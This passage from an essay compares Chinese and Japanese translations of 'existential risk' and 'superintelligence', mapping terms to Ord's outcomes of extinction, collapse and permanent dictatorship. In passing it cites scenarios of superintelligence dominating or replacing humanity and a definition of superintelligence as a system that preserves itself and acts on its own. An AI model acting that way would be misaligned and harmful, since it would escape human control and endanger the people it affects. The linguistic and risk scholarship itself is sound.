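The suffix 性 in the second term works roughly like "-ial" in English. It marks "survival" as a description of a kind of risk, so readers are less likely to think of a business in trouble. None of the five terms specifies whose survival or existence is at stake. With "AI" in front, 生存风险 could even mean a risk to the AI's survival, unless the writer adds 人类 (rénlèi, "humanity").

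### Staying alive and being there

Chinese speakers use 生存 only for living things and for things they talk about as if they were alive, such as companies. The word is used for survival in the wilderness and in the Darwinian slogan 适者生存 (shìzhě shēngcún, "the fit survive"). Writers on AI use it the same way. *How "Strong AI" Will Change the World*, a 2016 article on the website of the magazine People's Forum, reports Stuart Russell's worry that misused machines could threaten 人类的生存 (rénlèi de shēngcún, "the survival of humanity").

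存在 (cúnzài, "to exist") can apply to anything, including a chair, a law or a problem. As a verb, it often means no more than "there is", so 存在风险 is an everyday phrase for "there is a risk". The headline "AI存在风险" would look like the mild claim that AI has risks. In *Risk Change and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence*, a Fudan University report, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) complain that people who think of AI as a tool overlook 人工智能存在的存在论风险 (réngōng zhìnéng cúnzài de cúnzàilùn fēngxiǎn), "the ontological risks that exist in AI". The first 存在 is the everyday verb, and the second is part of 存在论 (cúnzàilùn, "theory of existence"), the Chinese name for ontology, the philosophical study of being.

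Existentialism is 存在主义 (cúnzài zhǔyì, "existence-ism") in Chinese, so a translator who knows "existential" from Sartre will think of 存在 first. 存在 can also mean "a being". Wang Jinlin (2023), a Fudan philosopher, asks in the title of an article whether ChatGPT is a new tool or a 新存在 (xīn cúnzài, "new being").

Still, 存在 can mean survival when the context is clear. In a 2017 discussion in the newspaper 文汇报 (Wénhuì Bào, "Wenhui Daily"), Yu Hai considered whether people might one day give silicon-based "life" a human heart. He said this concerned 人类自身的存在还是毁灭 (rénlèi zìshēn de cúnzài háishì huǐmiè, "humanity's own existence or destruction"). Because he contrasts it with destruction, 存在 clearly means survival here, not existence in the ontological sense. His phrase resembles the best-known Chinese version of "To be, or not to be", which uses 生存 instead of 存在, and he mentions *Hamlet* earlier in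 the same answer.

The words overlap in philosophy too. Chinese translators of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger use 存在 for being in general and 生存 for the human way of existing, and they call the study of the latter 生存论 (shēngcúnlùn, literally "theory of survival"). Yang and colleagues connect the risk from superintelligence with 生存论 in their list of key points, but their summary places the same risk at the level of 存在论 (ontology). One of their advisers, Wang Qingjie, co-edited a thirty-volume Chinese edition of Heidegger. A philosopher may therefore also find an existentialist meaning in 生存风险, while most newspaper readers will take 生存 to mean simply staying alive.

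### Three outcomes and five terms

The table below shows which of Ord's three outcomes an ordinary reader would probably count under each Chinese term. It uses a permanent world dictatorship as the example of the third outcome, unrecoverable dystopia. The answers are based on what the words mean, not on a survey of Chinese readers.

| Term | Extinction | Collapse without recovery | Permanent world dictatorship |
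|---|---|---|---|
| "Existential risk", as Ord defines it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 生存风险, 生存性风险 | Yes | Probably, if the survivors struggle to stay alive | Probably not, because people go on living |
| 生存危机 | Yes | Probably, for the same reason | Probably not |
| 存在风险 | Yes, if the reader sees that it is a term and not "there is a risk" | Unclear | Possibly, as a change in how people exist |
| 灭绝风险 | Yes | No, unless the survivors die out | No |

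Collapse is the hardest of the three to judge. *Toby Ord The Precipice*, McNicoll's (2021) review of Ord's book, gives the example of a runaway greenhouse effect that leaves a remnant of humanity "clinging to life". 生存 suits that case well, but it suits less well a case in which a few million farmers live in reasonable safety for a hundred thousand years and never rebuild a city or a university. Their survival isn't in doubt, but Ord would still count the outcome as an existential catastrophe.

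Neither "survival" nor "extinction" covers a permanent dictatorship. Some citizens might fear for their lives, but humanity would survive, and a stable regime might even protect it from other dangers. Readers who know only 生存风险 could reasonably conclude that such a regime solves the problem. Chinese officials sometimes speak of humanity's 生存 and 发展 (fāzhǎn, "development") together, and this wider phrase can cover a dictatorship that ends development while everyone stays alive. 存在 can also include a dictatorship more easily than 生存 does, because people could lose their way of existing without dying. But it can also include changes that are not catastrophes, such as a society in which most people no longer work.

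An explanatory phrase can convey the meaning better than any of the compounds. Han Shuifa, a philosopher at Peking University, writes in *Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that a superintelligence might bring the risk of humans being 被支配、奴役甚至消灭 (bèi zhīpèi, núyì shènzhì xiāomiè, "dominated, enslaved or even eliminated"). People are still alive in the first two outcomes, and "even" marks elimination as the worst case, so the phrase makes clear that the danger is not only death. Han leaves out permanence, which the technical definition requires, and he has machines in mind rather than a human dictator. His phrase is too long to serve as a name, and a writer who shortened it would probably keep only "eliminated".

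Other words for destruction differ slightly in what they cover. 灭亡 (mièwáng, "perish") is common for states and dynasties, so it fits a civilisation better than 灭绝 does. Yang Qingfeng's *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (2025) uses 灭亡 for both the end of human life and the danger facing human civilisation. Yang pairs it with 文明重置 (wénmíng chóngzhì, "civilisation reset"), which he compares to restarting a computer. He explains that people restart a computer to get it working normally again. The comparison therefore fits poorly with Ord's second outcome, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover.

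### English writers narrow the term too

English speakers also often reduce existential risk to extinction, even though their own term doesn't force them to, so this can't all be blamed on Chinese. Raines (2020), in *How to avoid extinction*, a review of Ord's book for Chatham House's magazine, says the book explores "a very simple question", how to avoid human extinction. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors, analyses the existential risk from AI using a two-step argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. A reader who met the English term in either text would understand it much as a Chinese reader would understand 生存风险.

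The most famous English statement on the subject, which hundreds of prominent people signed in 2023, says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't use the word "existential". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes the statement and in the next sentence refers to "this concern about existential risk", as if the two phrases were interchangeable. But the exact Chinese equivalent of "extinction" is 灭绝, so 灭绝风险 would translate the statement faithfully but would be a poor translation of Ord's "existential risk". If a translator used 生存风险 for both, Chinese readers couldn't tell that the signatories had made the narrower claim.

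Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, has written about the concept in English, where he didn't have to choose between 生存 and 存在. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, begin with a later paper by Bostrom, which again sorts risks by severity and scope. They describe his existential risks as threats to humanity's "long-term survival and potential". Then they divide scope into two parts and rename severity, which gives them three measures:

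- Involvement is the share of humanity that the event affects.
- Persistency is how long it takes for things to return to normal.
- Intensity is how badly the event harms the people it affects.

A risk is existential if it scores the maximum on intensity, involvement and persistency. Zeng and colleagues explain that such risks threaten "the very survival of humanity", and they drop the word "potential". Their measures are broader than their explanation. A permanent world dictatorship would affect everyone forever, so it would score the maximum on involvement and persistency. Whether it counts as existential depends on whether anything short of death can score the maximum on intensity, which Zeng and colleagues don't discuss. So a Chinese team narrowed the concept, but not because of a Chinese word.

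Their second distinction is between AI-induced and AI-involved existential risks. An AI-induced risk has a clear and strong causal connection with AI, through malicious use or a system that goes wrong. An AI-involved risk has a weaker connection, and they set aside three kinds. In the first, the world stops developing AI, technology stagnates, and climate change and resource exhaustion make society collapse. In the second, a country that fears its rivals' progress in AI launches a nuclear attack to stop them. In the third, a psychopath shows an AI system his plan to destroy humanity, mistakes its neutral analysis for approval, and carries out the plan.

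All three stories could end in an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. Zeng and colleagues are looking for rules that would constrain AI, so they exclude these stories, because a rule about AI systems wouldn't stop a frightened government from using nuclear weapons. The distinction also helps with Chinese, where "AI" and "survival risk" can be joined without a preposition or verb to show how they are related. A reader can't tell from the compound alone whether AI causes the danger, contributes to it, or is itself in danger.

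Zeng and colleagues also treat fiction as a separate source of ideas about existential risk. They list six novels, among them Daniel H. Wilson's *Robopocalypse* and C. Robert Cargill's *Sea of Rust*, in which robots have wiped out humanity and struggle to survive in a wasteland. Their own measures would exclude at least one of the six, Matthew Mather's *CyberStorm*, whose cyberattacks and snowstorm cut off New York City but affect only a small share of humanity. This loose use of "existential" is the opposite of the narrowing described above.

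The second of their four proposed prohibitions comes closest to covering the missing case, a permanent dictatorship. It would forbid AI systems from helping anyone carry out mass surveillance, control or manipulation without people's consent. A regime would need all three to last forever. But Zeng and colleagues' example is someone seizing every self-driving car and causing chaos, so they seem to have sudden destruction in mind. They would also allow exceptions that society approves, for instance through a democratic process, and they admit that these need clarifying.

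### A zombie game and a cliff

One problem with 生存危机, a possible translation of "existential risk", is that it is very close to 生化危机 (shēnghuà wēijī, "biochemical crisis"), the Chinese title of the Resident Evil games. The two terms share three of their four characters. Todd (2018) reported the resemblance in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, as part of a wider case against translating such ideas early. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had lived in China for almost a year and spoke basic conversational Chinese.

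Resident Evil is a horror series about zombies and biological weapons. The resemblance is awkward because engineered diseases are among the dangers that people who study existential risk take most seriously. The similarity may lead readers to associate a real danger with entertainment. Todd concluded that the term "doesn't have the credibility one might want". This is plausible, but he cited no test on readers and didn't report that anyone had laughed at the term or that an article had failed because of it.

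Some support comes from Yang, who uses 生存危机 in his 2025 article without apparent embarrassment. He suggests that people may have watched too many dystopian films to respond strongly to warnings about superintelligence, and he accuses the media of exaggerating the conflict between people and machines to attract attention. If he is right, warnings about AI face this problem whichever Chinese term a writer uses, and a term that resembles the title of a zombie game makes it slightly worse. A writer can avoid the resemblance by replacing 危机 ("crisis") with 风险 ("risk"), which is also more accurate, since an existential risk may never become a crisis.

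A post by gpcn, a group concerned with China and global priorities, gives the Chinese title of Ord's *The precipice* as 危崖 (wēiyá, "perilous cliff"). Ord uses "the Precipice" to mean the period that began on 16 July 1945 with the first atomic bomb test, when people gained the power to destroy themselves. The Chinese title keeps the image of standing at the edge of a drop. It shares the character 危 ("danger") with 危机 but looks nothing like the title of the game.

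The cliff image also avoids the choice between survival, existence and extinction. Someone who falls off a cliff may die or may lie injured at the bottom forever, and readers needn't decide which until Ord explains his three outcomes. The image works well as a book title because the book has room for that explanation, but it can't replace a technical term, because a government or research group needs a literal name for the risk it is assessing. gpcn names one other translation from the same effort, that of Russell's *Human Compatible*, whose Chinese title, AI新生 (AI xīnshēng, "AI new life"), also avoids the vocabulary of risk.

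### When existence really means being

Several Chinese philosophers do write about AI as a question of being. The best known is Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, whose proposals don't fit the idea that these philosophers mistook "existential risk" for a reference to existentialism. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* summarises a long essay in which Zhao separates near-term worries, such as unemployment and AI weapons, from the danger of superintelligence, which he regards as an existential risk.

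Zhao sets two conditions for making superintelligence safe. Energy should be practically unlimited, for instance from extremely efficient solar power, so that people and machines needn't compete for it. An AI system should also contain a kind of bomb that destroys it if it tries to rewrite its own program. He also wants a new world politics based on his idea of 天下 (tiānxià, "all under heaven"). The energy condition shows that Zhao understands the survival argument and isn't worried only about the meaning of life, because it addresses the danger that a more powerful rival could take what people need to live.

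Zhao's second argument uses 存在. Yang explains his idea of a 存在的升级 (cúnzài de shēngjí, "upgrade of existence"), which happens when a technology or an institution opens up a new possible kind of life and defines a new possible world. Such an upgrade is a revolution in how people exist, which is more than progress within the life they already have. Zhao later developed the related idea of a 存在论事件 (cúnzàilùn shìjiàn, "ontological event"). Yang and colleagues quote his revised definition from 2023, which covers any historical event big enough to change the structure of civilisation and the way people exist. New beliefs, values and political systems can qualify, as can machines.

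That definition does not include harm. The invention of writing would presumably count as an ontological event, and few people would call it a catastrophe, whereas an existential risk is by definition a risk of losing something. Yang remarks that Zhao and another philosopher, Wang Tian'en, look at the upgrade of existence from its positive side. Zhao's second argument is therefore separate. It is about how deeply AI may change human life, and he could be right about it even if the probability of extinction were zero. The title of his 2022 book, 人工智能的神话或悲歌 (Réngōng zhìnéng de shénhuà huò bēigē), leaves both possibilities open with the word "or", which also appears in the title of Zhou's English review, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*.

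The two arguments overlap on Ord's third outcome. Yang quotes a prediction that superintelligence could become another kind of subject and another lawmaker. If a machine made the laws and people could never take that power back, they would be alive but would have lost control of their future, which is very close to a permanent dictatorship. Noema's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* reports that many Chinese philosophers worry about shrinking autonomy and the loss of purpose and meaning in human life. Choosing 生存 makes these worries look like a separate topic, although the English definition includes an extreme and permanent loss of autonomy.

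Attaching the word "risk" to ontology causes confusion. Yang and colleagues divide AI risks into 经验性风险 (jīngyànxìng fēngxiǎn, "empirical risk") and 存在论风险 (cúnzàilùn fēngxiǎn, "ontological risk"). The first group contains misinformation, misuse, deception and chatbots that invent facts. The second consists of changes in how people live and exist that come with superintelligence, however it is used. Borrowing Heidegger's language, they describe people as "thrown" into intelligent systems and forced to exist together with them.

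Yang and colleagues' main example is an American man who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini and killed himself about two months later. His father has sued Google. The researchers argue that no fault in a component explains such a death, because the danger grew inside the relationship and changed how the man thought and felt. They call this a 球状风险 (qiúzhuàng fēngxiǎn, "spherical risk"), after the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's theory that people always live inside shared spaces, or spheres. They think the usual method, which is to identify a risk, estimate its probability and then manage it, fails when the technology is changing the person at risk.

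This may be a good account of what happened to him, but it doesn't describe existential risk in Bostrom's sense, because Bostrom's classification starts from how many people a risk threatens and this case concerns one person. If a translator used 存在论风险 for "existential risk", Chinese readers would see the same term applied to one person's tragedy and to the end of humanity. Yang's English wording avoids this confusion by using "ontological". The English title of his 2026 article on superintelligence includes "ontological dilemmas", and in the English abstract of the 2025 article he calls the deepest of his three breaks in AI's development "ontological". An English reader who searched for "existential risk" would therefore miss both articles.

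English has the same double meaning, and some writers use it on purpose. *AI Is an Existential Threat* (Eisikovits, 2023), an opinion piece by an American philosopher whose full title adds "Just Not the Way You Think", describes the risk as "more philosophical than apocalyptic". In China, *AI Anxiety* (Shen and Hu, 2025) examines people's fear that technology will replace them and leave their lives without value. It distinguishes 怕 (pà, "fear") from 畏 (wèi, "dread"), as existentialists do. Eisikovits's wordplay depends on one adjective having both meanings, so a Chinese translator of his title would have to choose between 生存, which loses the philosophical meaning, and 存在, which loses the sense of threat.

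The choice of term can affect what people think should be done. Yang treats 生存焦虑 (shēngcún jiāolǜ, "survival anxiety") as a psychological reaction rather than a strict philosophical concept, but he says it drives people to look for ways to keep superintelligence under control. He doesn't think an upgrade of existence has such a simple solution. For superintelligence, he prefers the term 存在的飞跃 (cúnzài de fēiyuè, "leap of existence"), modelled on the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard's leap of faith. People trust today's AI conditionally, as a tool, but Yang suggests they may have to trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God when he prepared to sacrifice his son.

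Someone worried about extinction would see unconditional trust in a superintelligence as the mistake to prevent. Yang has since moved some way towards that position. In the 2026 report, he and his colleagues propose a contract between people and machines that requires an AI system to stop when it meets a moral conflict it can't resolve and leave the decision to a human committee.

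## Existential risk in Japanese: survival, existentialism or extinction

Japanese writers have translated "existential risk" in at least six ways. All six terms end in リスク (risuku), the English word "risk" in katakana, but each begins with a word written in Chinese characters. Readers who know no English can therefore guess at the meaning, which they can't do with アライメント ("alignment"), but their guesses will differ depending on the term.

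| Japanese term | Literal sense | What it suggests without a definition |
|---|---|---|
| 存亡リスク (sonbō risuku) | "survival-or-destruction risk" | A threat to a nation or a company |
| 存続リスク (sonzoku risuku) | "continuation risk" | Doubt about whether an institution can keep going |
| 実存的リスク (jitsuzonteki risuku) | "existential risk", with the existentialists' word | A crisis in one person's life |
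| 存在リスク (sonzai risuku) | "existence risk" | Little that is definite |
| 絶滅リスク (zetsumetsu risuku) | "extinction risk" | The death of a species |
| 滅亡リスク (metsubō risuku) | "ruin risk" | The fall of a kingdom, or the end of the world |

存亡リスク is the most carefully defined of the terms. The word 存亡 joins 存 ("remain") and 亡 ("perish"), so it refers more to whether something will survive than to a particular outcome. Japanese speakers use it about countries, companies and political parties. A well-known set phrase, 危急存亡の秋 (kikyū sonbō no toki, "the hour of danger, when survival is at stake"), comes from a letter that the Chinese minister Zhuge Liang wrote to his emperor in the third century, when he was worried about the fate of their state.

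### How Ord's translators stretch 存亡

Chapter 2 of *The precipice*, translated with Ord's special permission, is part of the Japanese materials for an introductory course on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The translators define two terms and put the English in brackets after each. 存亡的破局 (sonbōteki hakyoku, "survival-or-destruction catastrophe") is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and 存亡リスク is a risk that threatens to destroy that potential. Neither definition mentions death, so readers have to give 存亡 a wider meaning than it normally has.

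Ord's chapter describes the two outcomes in which people survive, an unrecoverable collapse and a permanent world dictatorship, before giving his definitions. He compares the dictatorship to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and regards it as almost equivalent to extinction. These examples show readers of the chapter what 亡 ("perish") now has to include, but someone who sees 存亡リスク in a headline doesn't have them.

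The definition also leaves out disasters that 存亡 would normally cover. Ord borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a nuclear war kills 99 per cent of the world's people and brings a dark age lasting centuries, but the survivors eventually rebuild civilisation. Every present-day state would presumably have perished, and 存亡 would be an apt word for their fate. The war still isn't an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, because humanity recovers. He thinks recovery from a collapse is more likely than not, because people have founded civilisations independently at least seven times and survivors would have crops, livestock and ready-made materials in the ruins.

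The translators' word for "potential", 可能性 (kanōsei), is ambiguous too. It can mean what someone may become or the possibility or likelihood of an event. In the same chapter, 人類の可能性 (jinrui no kanōsei) is everything humanity could achieve, while 人類滅亡の可能性 (jinrui metsubō no kanōsei) is the possibility that humanity will perish. Ord's comparison of humanity to a child uses the first sense, since the child's parents try to protect her 可能性 from accidents, trauma and poor schooling. When Ord discusses the odds of a catastrophe, the translators mostly switch to 確率 (kakuritsu, "probability"), which has only the second sense.

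They use 存亡リスク very consistently, with one slip to 存亡的リスク (sonbōteki risuku), which adds the suffix 的 ("-ic" or "-al") without changing the meaning. A more misleading sentence describes a true 存亡的破局 as the decisive moment when humanity failed in its own 存続 (sonzoku, "continuation"), although humanity does continue under Ord's world dictatorship. The ordinary meaning of 存亡 seems to have returned a few pages after the definition set it aside.

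### A word for nations

Ord uses "existential risk" only for threats to humanity as a whole, and he warns readers about the phrase "an existential threat to this country", which the translators render with 存亡的脅威 (sonbōteki kyōi, "survival-or-destruction threat"). He thinks many such claims are exaggerated. He grants that the idea is similar, since a country or a culture can also lose its long-term potential forever, but he thinks it is very important to reserve the term for all of humanity. His warning concerns one common use of the English adjective, but it goes against the main use of the Japanese noun 存亡, which usually refers to the survival or destruction of a nation.

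A national reading would also hide one of Ord's main arguments, that governments neglect existential risk because most of the benefit of reducing it goes to foreigners. Britain has less than 1 per cent of the world's people, so if it acted alone it would pay the whole cost and receive about a hundredth of the benefit. By the same reasoning, Russia would receive about a fiftieth, the United States a twentieth and China a fifth. A reader who takes 存亡リスク to mean a danger to Japan could reasonably assume that the Japanese government already has every reason to deal with it.

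Japanese security law has a separate term for a threat to the nation, 存立危機事態 (sonritsu kiki jitai, "situation in which continued existence is in crisis"). It applies when an armed attack on a close partner endangers Japan's survival. It shares only one character with 存亡リスク, so readers are unlikely to confuse the two. Writers can rule out reading 存亡リスク as a risk to the nation by putting 人類 (jinrui, "humanity") in front, as Ord's translators do with 人類存亡リスク (jinrui sonbō risuku) when discussing advanced AI.

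### A ten per cent chance of what?

In January 2024, an X user called bioshok3 wrote AIのもたらす深刻なリスクとその歴史的背景 (AI no motarasu shinkoku na risuku to sono rekishiteki haikei, "The serious risks AI brings and their historical background"), a Japanese overview of AI risk with more than 140 pages. The overview uses the same two terms as Ord's translators. It gives Bostrom's definition of 存亡リスク and adds that the term includes a civilisation that can't recover and an authoritarian dystopia. It also distinguishes 存亡リスク from the wider category of global catastrophic risk, which includes a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity.

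bioshok3 usually keeps extinction and existential risk apart when reporting the events of 2023. The statement that hundreds of prominent people signed that year, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, warns of extinction, and bioshok3 translates this exactly, with 絶滅 (zetsumetsu, "extinction"). For warnings by the UN secretary-general and by Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, the overview has 存亡. A Japanese reader can therefore see that the signatories made the narrower claim.

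English speakers use "p(doom)" for the probability that AI ends in disaster, and bioshok3 translates it as 人類存亡確率 (jinrui sonbō kakuritsu, "probability of humanity's survival or destruction"). The overview puts the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's figure at 10 per cent. Taken literally, the probability that humanity either survives or perishes is 100 per cent, so a reader new to the subject might wonder which outcome has a 10 per cent chance, though the context makes it clear enough. The phrase works only if 存亡 means "destruction", which on its own doesn't suggest a dystopia where people are still alive.

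That difference can more than double an estimate. According to bioshok3, Paul Christiano gives a 20 per cent chance that most people die and a further 26 per cent chance that most people live on in an undesirable future. If that future is permanent, his figure for existential catastrophe is up to 46 per cent, but a reader who thinks only of death would count just the 20. The overview also gives three similar figures close together: Ord's 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years, a paper's 5 to 10 per cent for 人類存亡 (jinrui sonbō, "humanity's survival or destruction"), and a median of 5 to 10 per cent from a 2023 survey of experts, which bioshok3 describes as being about 絶滅. These figures answer different questions. Someone who worried mainly about a permanent dictatorship, for example, could give a high probability of existential catastrophe and a low probability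 of extinction.

### Extinction, ruin and the dung fly

絶滅 and 滅亡 (metsubō, "ruin" or "fall") both describe the end of humanity, but biologists use 絶滅 for species, as in 絶滅危惧種 (zetsumetsu kigushu, "endangered species"), while historians use 滅亡 for kingdoms and empires. 人類滅亡 (jinrui metsubō, "the fall of humanity") also suggests prophecy, since it appeared in the subtitle of Gotō Ben's 1973 bestseller about Nostradamus, in which he told Japanese readers to expect the end in July 1999. Ord complains that people know the subject mostly from overblown action films and otherwise joke about it, and his translators use 人類滅亡 for the subject of those jokes.

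Japanese Wikipedia's article on human extinction is called 人類の絶滅 (jinrui no zetsumetsu), and 人類滅亡 redirects to it. Its editors note that every past prediction of the end has failed, so people may dismiss the next one as they would a warning from a child who tells lies. If so, a writer who wants readers to take a new argument about AI seriously has a reason to avoid 滅亡.

The April 2026 version uses four of the six terms in the table above. 滅亡リスク appears in a section heading about awareness of the danger, and 絶滅リスク in the discussion of whether individuals can do anything about it. 存続リスク is used in a passage on psychology and in the Japanese name of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The ethics section then introduces 存亡リスク with a definition, as if it were a new idea. Nothing in the text indicates that 存続リスク in the centre's name and 存亡リスク in the ethics section translate the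 same English phrase.

The editors define 存亡リスク more broadly than extinction, as a risk that humanity dies out or that human civilisation stops developing. The second part would cover Bostrom's "crunch", in which human life continues but never gets beyond its present form. But the definition doesn't require the halt to be permanent, so fifty years of stagnation might qualify. It might also exclude a permanent dictatorship that kept inventing better surveillance, since that could count as development.

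The choice of word has changed the meaning of one sentence in the Japanese Wikipedia article. Bostrom complained in his paper on existential risks that scholars had written more about the life habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. In the Japanese article, he complains that there is far more research on the dung fly's 絶滅リスク (extinction risk) than on humanity's. An editor who took "existential risk" to mean extinction could easily make that mistake, because flies can become extinct. It is much harder to make with Ord's definition in mind, because that definition concerns humanity's long-term potential.

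絶滅 can also be too broad. The same article discusses a future in which our descendants evolve into another species, or people create one through genetic engineering, and the new species displaces *Homo sapiens*. Biologically, that would be an extinction. But Ord doesn't exclude our successors from "humanity", so he needn't count our replacement as an existential catastrophe if they achieved everything we could have hoped for, though he might still object to how it happened. Translating "existential risk" as 絶滅リスク therefore leaves out the dictatorship, which Ord includes, and covers replacement by a flourishing successor species, which he may not count.

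### Why 実存 sounds personal

Japanese philosophers distinguish two kinds of existence. 存在 (sonzai) is being in general and appears in the Japanese titles of Heidegger's *Being and Time* and Sartre's *Being and Nothingness*. 実存 (jitsuzon) is a contraction of 現実存在 (genjitsu sonzai, "actual existence") and is usually credited to the philosopher Kuki Shūzō, who attended Heidegger's lectures in the 1920s. It translates *Existenz*, Heidegger's term for the human way of existing, and forms the Japanese word for existentialism, 実存主義 (jitsuzon shugi, "existence-ism").

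Most educated Japanese readers know 実存 from Sartre's slogan 実存は本質に先立つ (jitsuzon wa honshitsu ni sakidatsu, "existence precedes essence"). Sartre meant that people, unlike tools, exist before they have a purpose and must decide for themselves what to be. 実存 therefore refers to the existence of an individual who has to make this choice and may feel anxious about it. An existential crisis, in which someone doubts that their life has any meaning, is 実存的危機 (jitsuzonteki kiki), so 実存的リスク sounds like the risk of having one. A headline about AI's 実存的リスク could easily introduce an article about people who lose their jobs to a machine and no longer feel they have a purpose.

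A short definition can prevent this misunderstanding. A note headed 実存的リスク on the note-sharing site Scrapbox explains it as a term effective altruists use for the destruction of 生命の長期的な可能性 (seimei no chōkiteki na kanōsei, "the long-term potential of life"). The English word "life" covers both 生命 (seimei), life as opposed to death or inanimate matter, and 人生 (jinsei), the life a person leads, as in 人生の意味 (jinsei no imi, "the meaning of one's life"). Because the note uses 生命, a reader who gets as far as the definition will see that the term isn't about a personal crisis. The note then lists human extinction, worldwide pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear war and artificial general intelligence. The list mixes an outcome with several possible causes, but extinction is only one item in it.

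There is a reasonable case for 実存的リスク. Few people use 実存 in daily conversation, so readers who see it next to "risk" can tell it is a technical term and may look it up, whereas most readers will think they already understand 絶滅リスク. 実存的リスク also doesn't suggest that everybody dies. It fits a world dictatorship, the outcome the survival words describe worst, fairly well, because a regime that keeps people alive but takes away every choice attacks what Sartre thought was distinctive about being human.

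実存 makes the most extreme outcome sound mild. A warning that AI could kill everyone should be clear without further explanation. The word also suggests the individual, while Bostrom and Ord are concerned with the species. It would suit a philosophy journal, where readers expect authors to define their terms, better than a newspaper or a parliamentary debate.

The case for 存在リスク is weaker. The online glossary entry *existential risk* uses it, but much of the entry is still in English, which suggests that nobody thought hard about the Japanese. The entry also treats global catastrophic risks as one type of existential risk, although bioshok3 and most researchers regard them as the wider category. Japanese readers can't misread the term as "there is a risk", as Chinese readers can, because the verb comes last in Japanese and that statement would be リスクが存在する (risuku ga sonzai suru). But they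 could still read "AIの存在リスク" (AI no sonzai risuku) as the risk that comes from AI existing at all.

### The three outcomes in Japanese and Chinese

All the Japanese terms except 実存的リスク and 存在リスク clearly cover extinction. 存亡リスク and 滅亡リスク also cover a collapse without recovery, because a civilisation can perish while people live on, but 絶滅リスク doesn't. Only 実存的リスク covers a permanent world dictatorship at all comfortably. Readers who know Ord's definition will include it under 存亡リスク, but others probably won't. As with the Chinese terms, these judgements are based on what the words mean.

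The leading survival words in Chinese and Japanese give similar results, with one difference. Chinese 生存 (shēngcún, "survival") fits badly when the survivors of a collapse live safely but never rebuild. Japanese 存亡 refers to the fate of a larger whole, so its ordinary meaning covers the loss of the survivors' civilisation even though they are in no danger themselves. However, that larger whole is normally a nation.

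Existentialism also causes different problems in Chinese and Japanese. Chinese translators of Heidegger use 生存 where Japanese translators use 実存, but 生存 is also an everyday word, so 生存风险 can read as ordinary language. A Japanese translator has to choose between an everyday word and the philosophical term 実存.

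## Superintelligence in both languages

Translators have had less trouble with "superintelligence" than with "existential risk". Most of the Chinese and Japanese terms contain the character 超 ("exceed"), so someone seeing one for the first time will correctly guess that it means something cleverer than people. What else the term suggests depends on whether the writer strengthens 超 to 超级 ("super") and whether the second half of the word means intelligence or wisdom.

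| Term | Literal sense | What it suggests without a definition |
|---|---|---|
| 超级智能 (chāojí zhìnéng) | "super-grade intelligence" | The top of a scale |
| 超智能 (chāo zhìnéng) | "beyond" + "intelligence" | Something past the human kind |
| 超级人工智能 (chāojí réngōng zhìnéng) | "super-grade artificial intelligence" | A very good version of today's AI |
| 超智慧 (chāo zhìhuì), in Taiwan | "beyond" + "wisdom" | A mind wiser than any sage |
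| 超知能 (chōchinō) | "beyond" + "intelligence" | Something past the human kind |
| 人工超知能 (jinkō chōchinō) | "artificial" + "beyond" + "intelligence" | The same, and clearly a machine |
| スーパーインテリジェンス (sūpā interijensu) | the English sound | A foreign technical term |

### What 超 and 超级 add

As a verb, 超 means to overtake or exceed, as in 超车 (chāochē, "overtake a vehicle"), so it already conveys the comparison with human brains in Bostrom's definition. The character also brings comics and films to mind. 超人 (chāorén, "beyond-human") is the Chinese name for Superman, and 超能力 (Japanese chōnōryoku, "beyond-ability") means psychic powers. Many Japanese speakers also use 超 casually to mean "very". 超智能 and 超知能 are therefore clear, but they sound a little like science fiction.

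超级 adds 级 ("grade" or "class") to 超 and is the ordinary Chinese equivalent of "super-". It appears in 超级市场 (chāojí shìchǎng, "super-grade market"), the word for a supermarket, which most people shorten to 超市 (chāoshì). This gives 超级智能 a commercial association that 超智能 lacks, although 超级大国 (chāojí dàguó, "super-grade big country"), the word for a superpower such as the United States, has no such association. Borrowing the English sound into Japanese also brings supermarkets to mind, because スーパー (sūpā) on its own is the everyday Japanese word for one.

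The character 级 ("grade" or "level") implies a scale, which may matter more than the association with supermarkets. In their 2026 report on superintelligence, Yang and colleagues object to treating narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence as stages of one continuous development, and to sorting AI systems into levels, as researchers at Google DeepMind do with a six-step scale. They see superintelligence as a break with everything before it. Yet their title uses 超级智能, which literally describes the next grade up, so 超智能 would have suited their argument slightly better.

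Yang and colleagues also change the definition. They write that superintelligence no longer just describes something that exceeds all human abilities, but now means a system with first-person experience and self-awareness that knows how to preserve itself and acts on its own. Nothing in the characters of 超级智能 requires this change. Bostrom's definition concerns only what a system can do, so a machine that outperformed everyone would qualify even if it felt nothing. Someone who accepted their definition could stop worrying on hearing that AI isn't conscious, but that wouldn't affect Bostrom's argument about risk.

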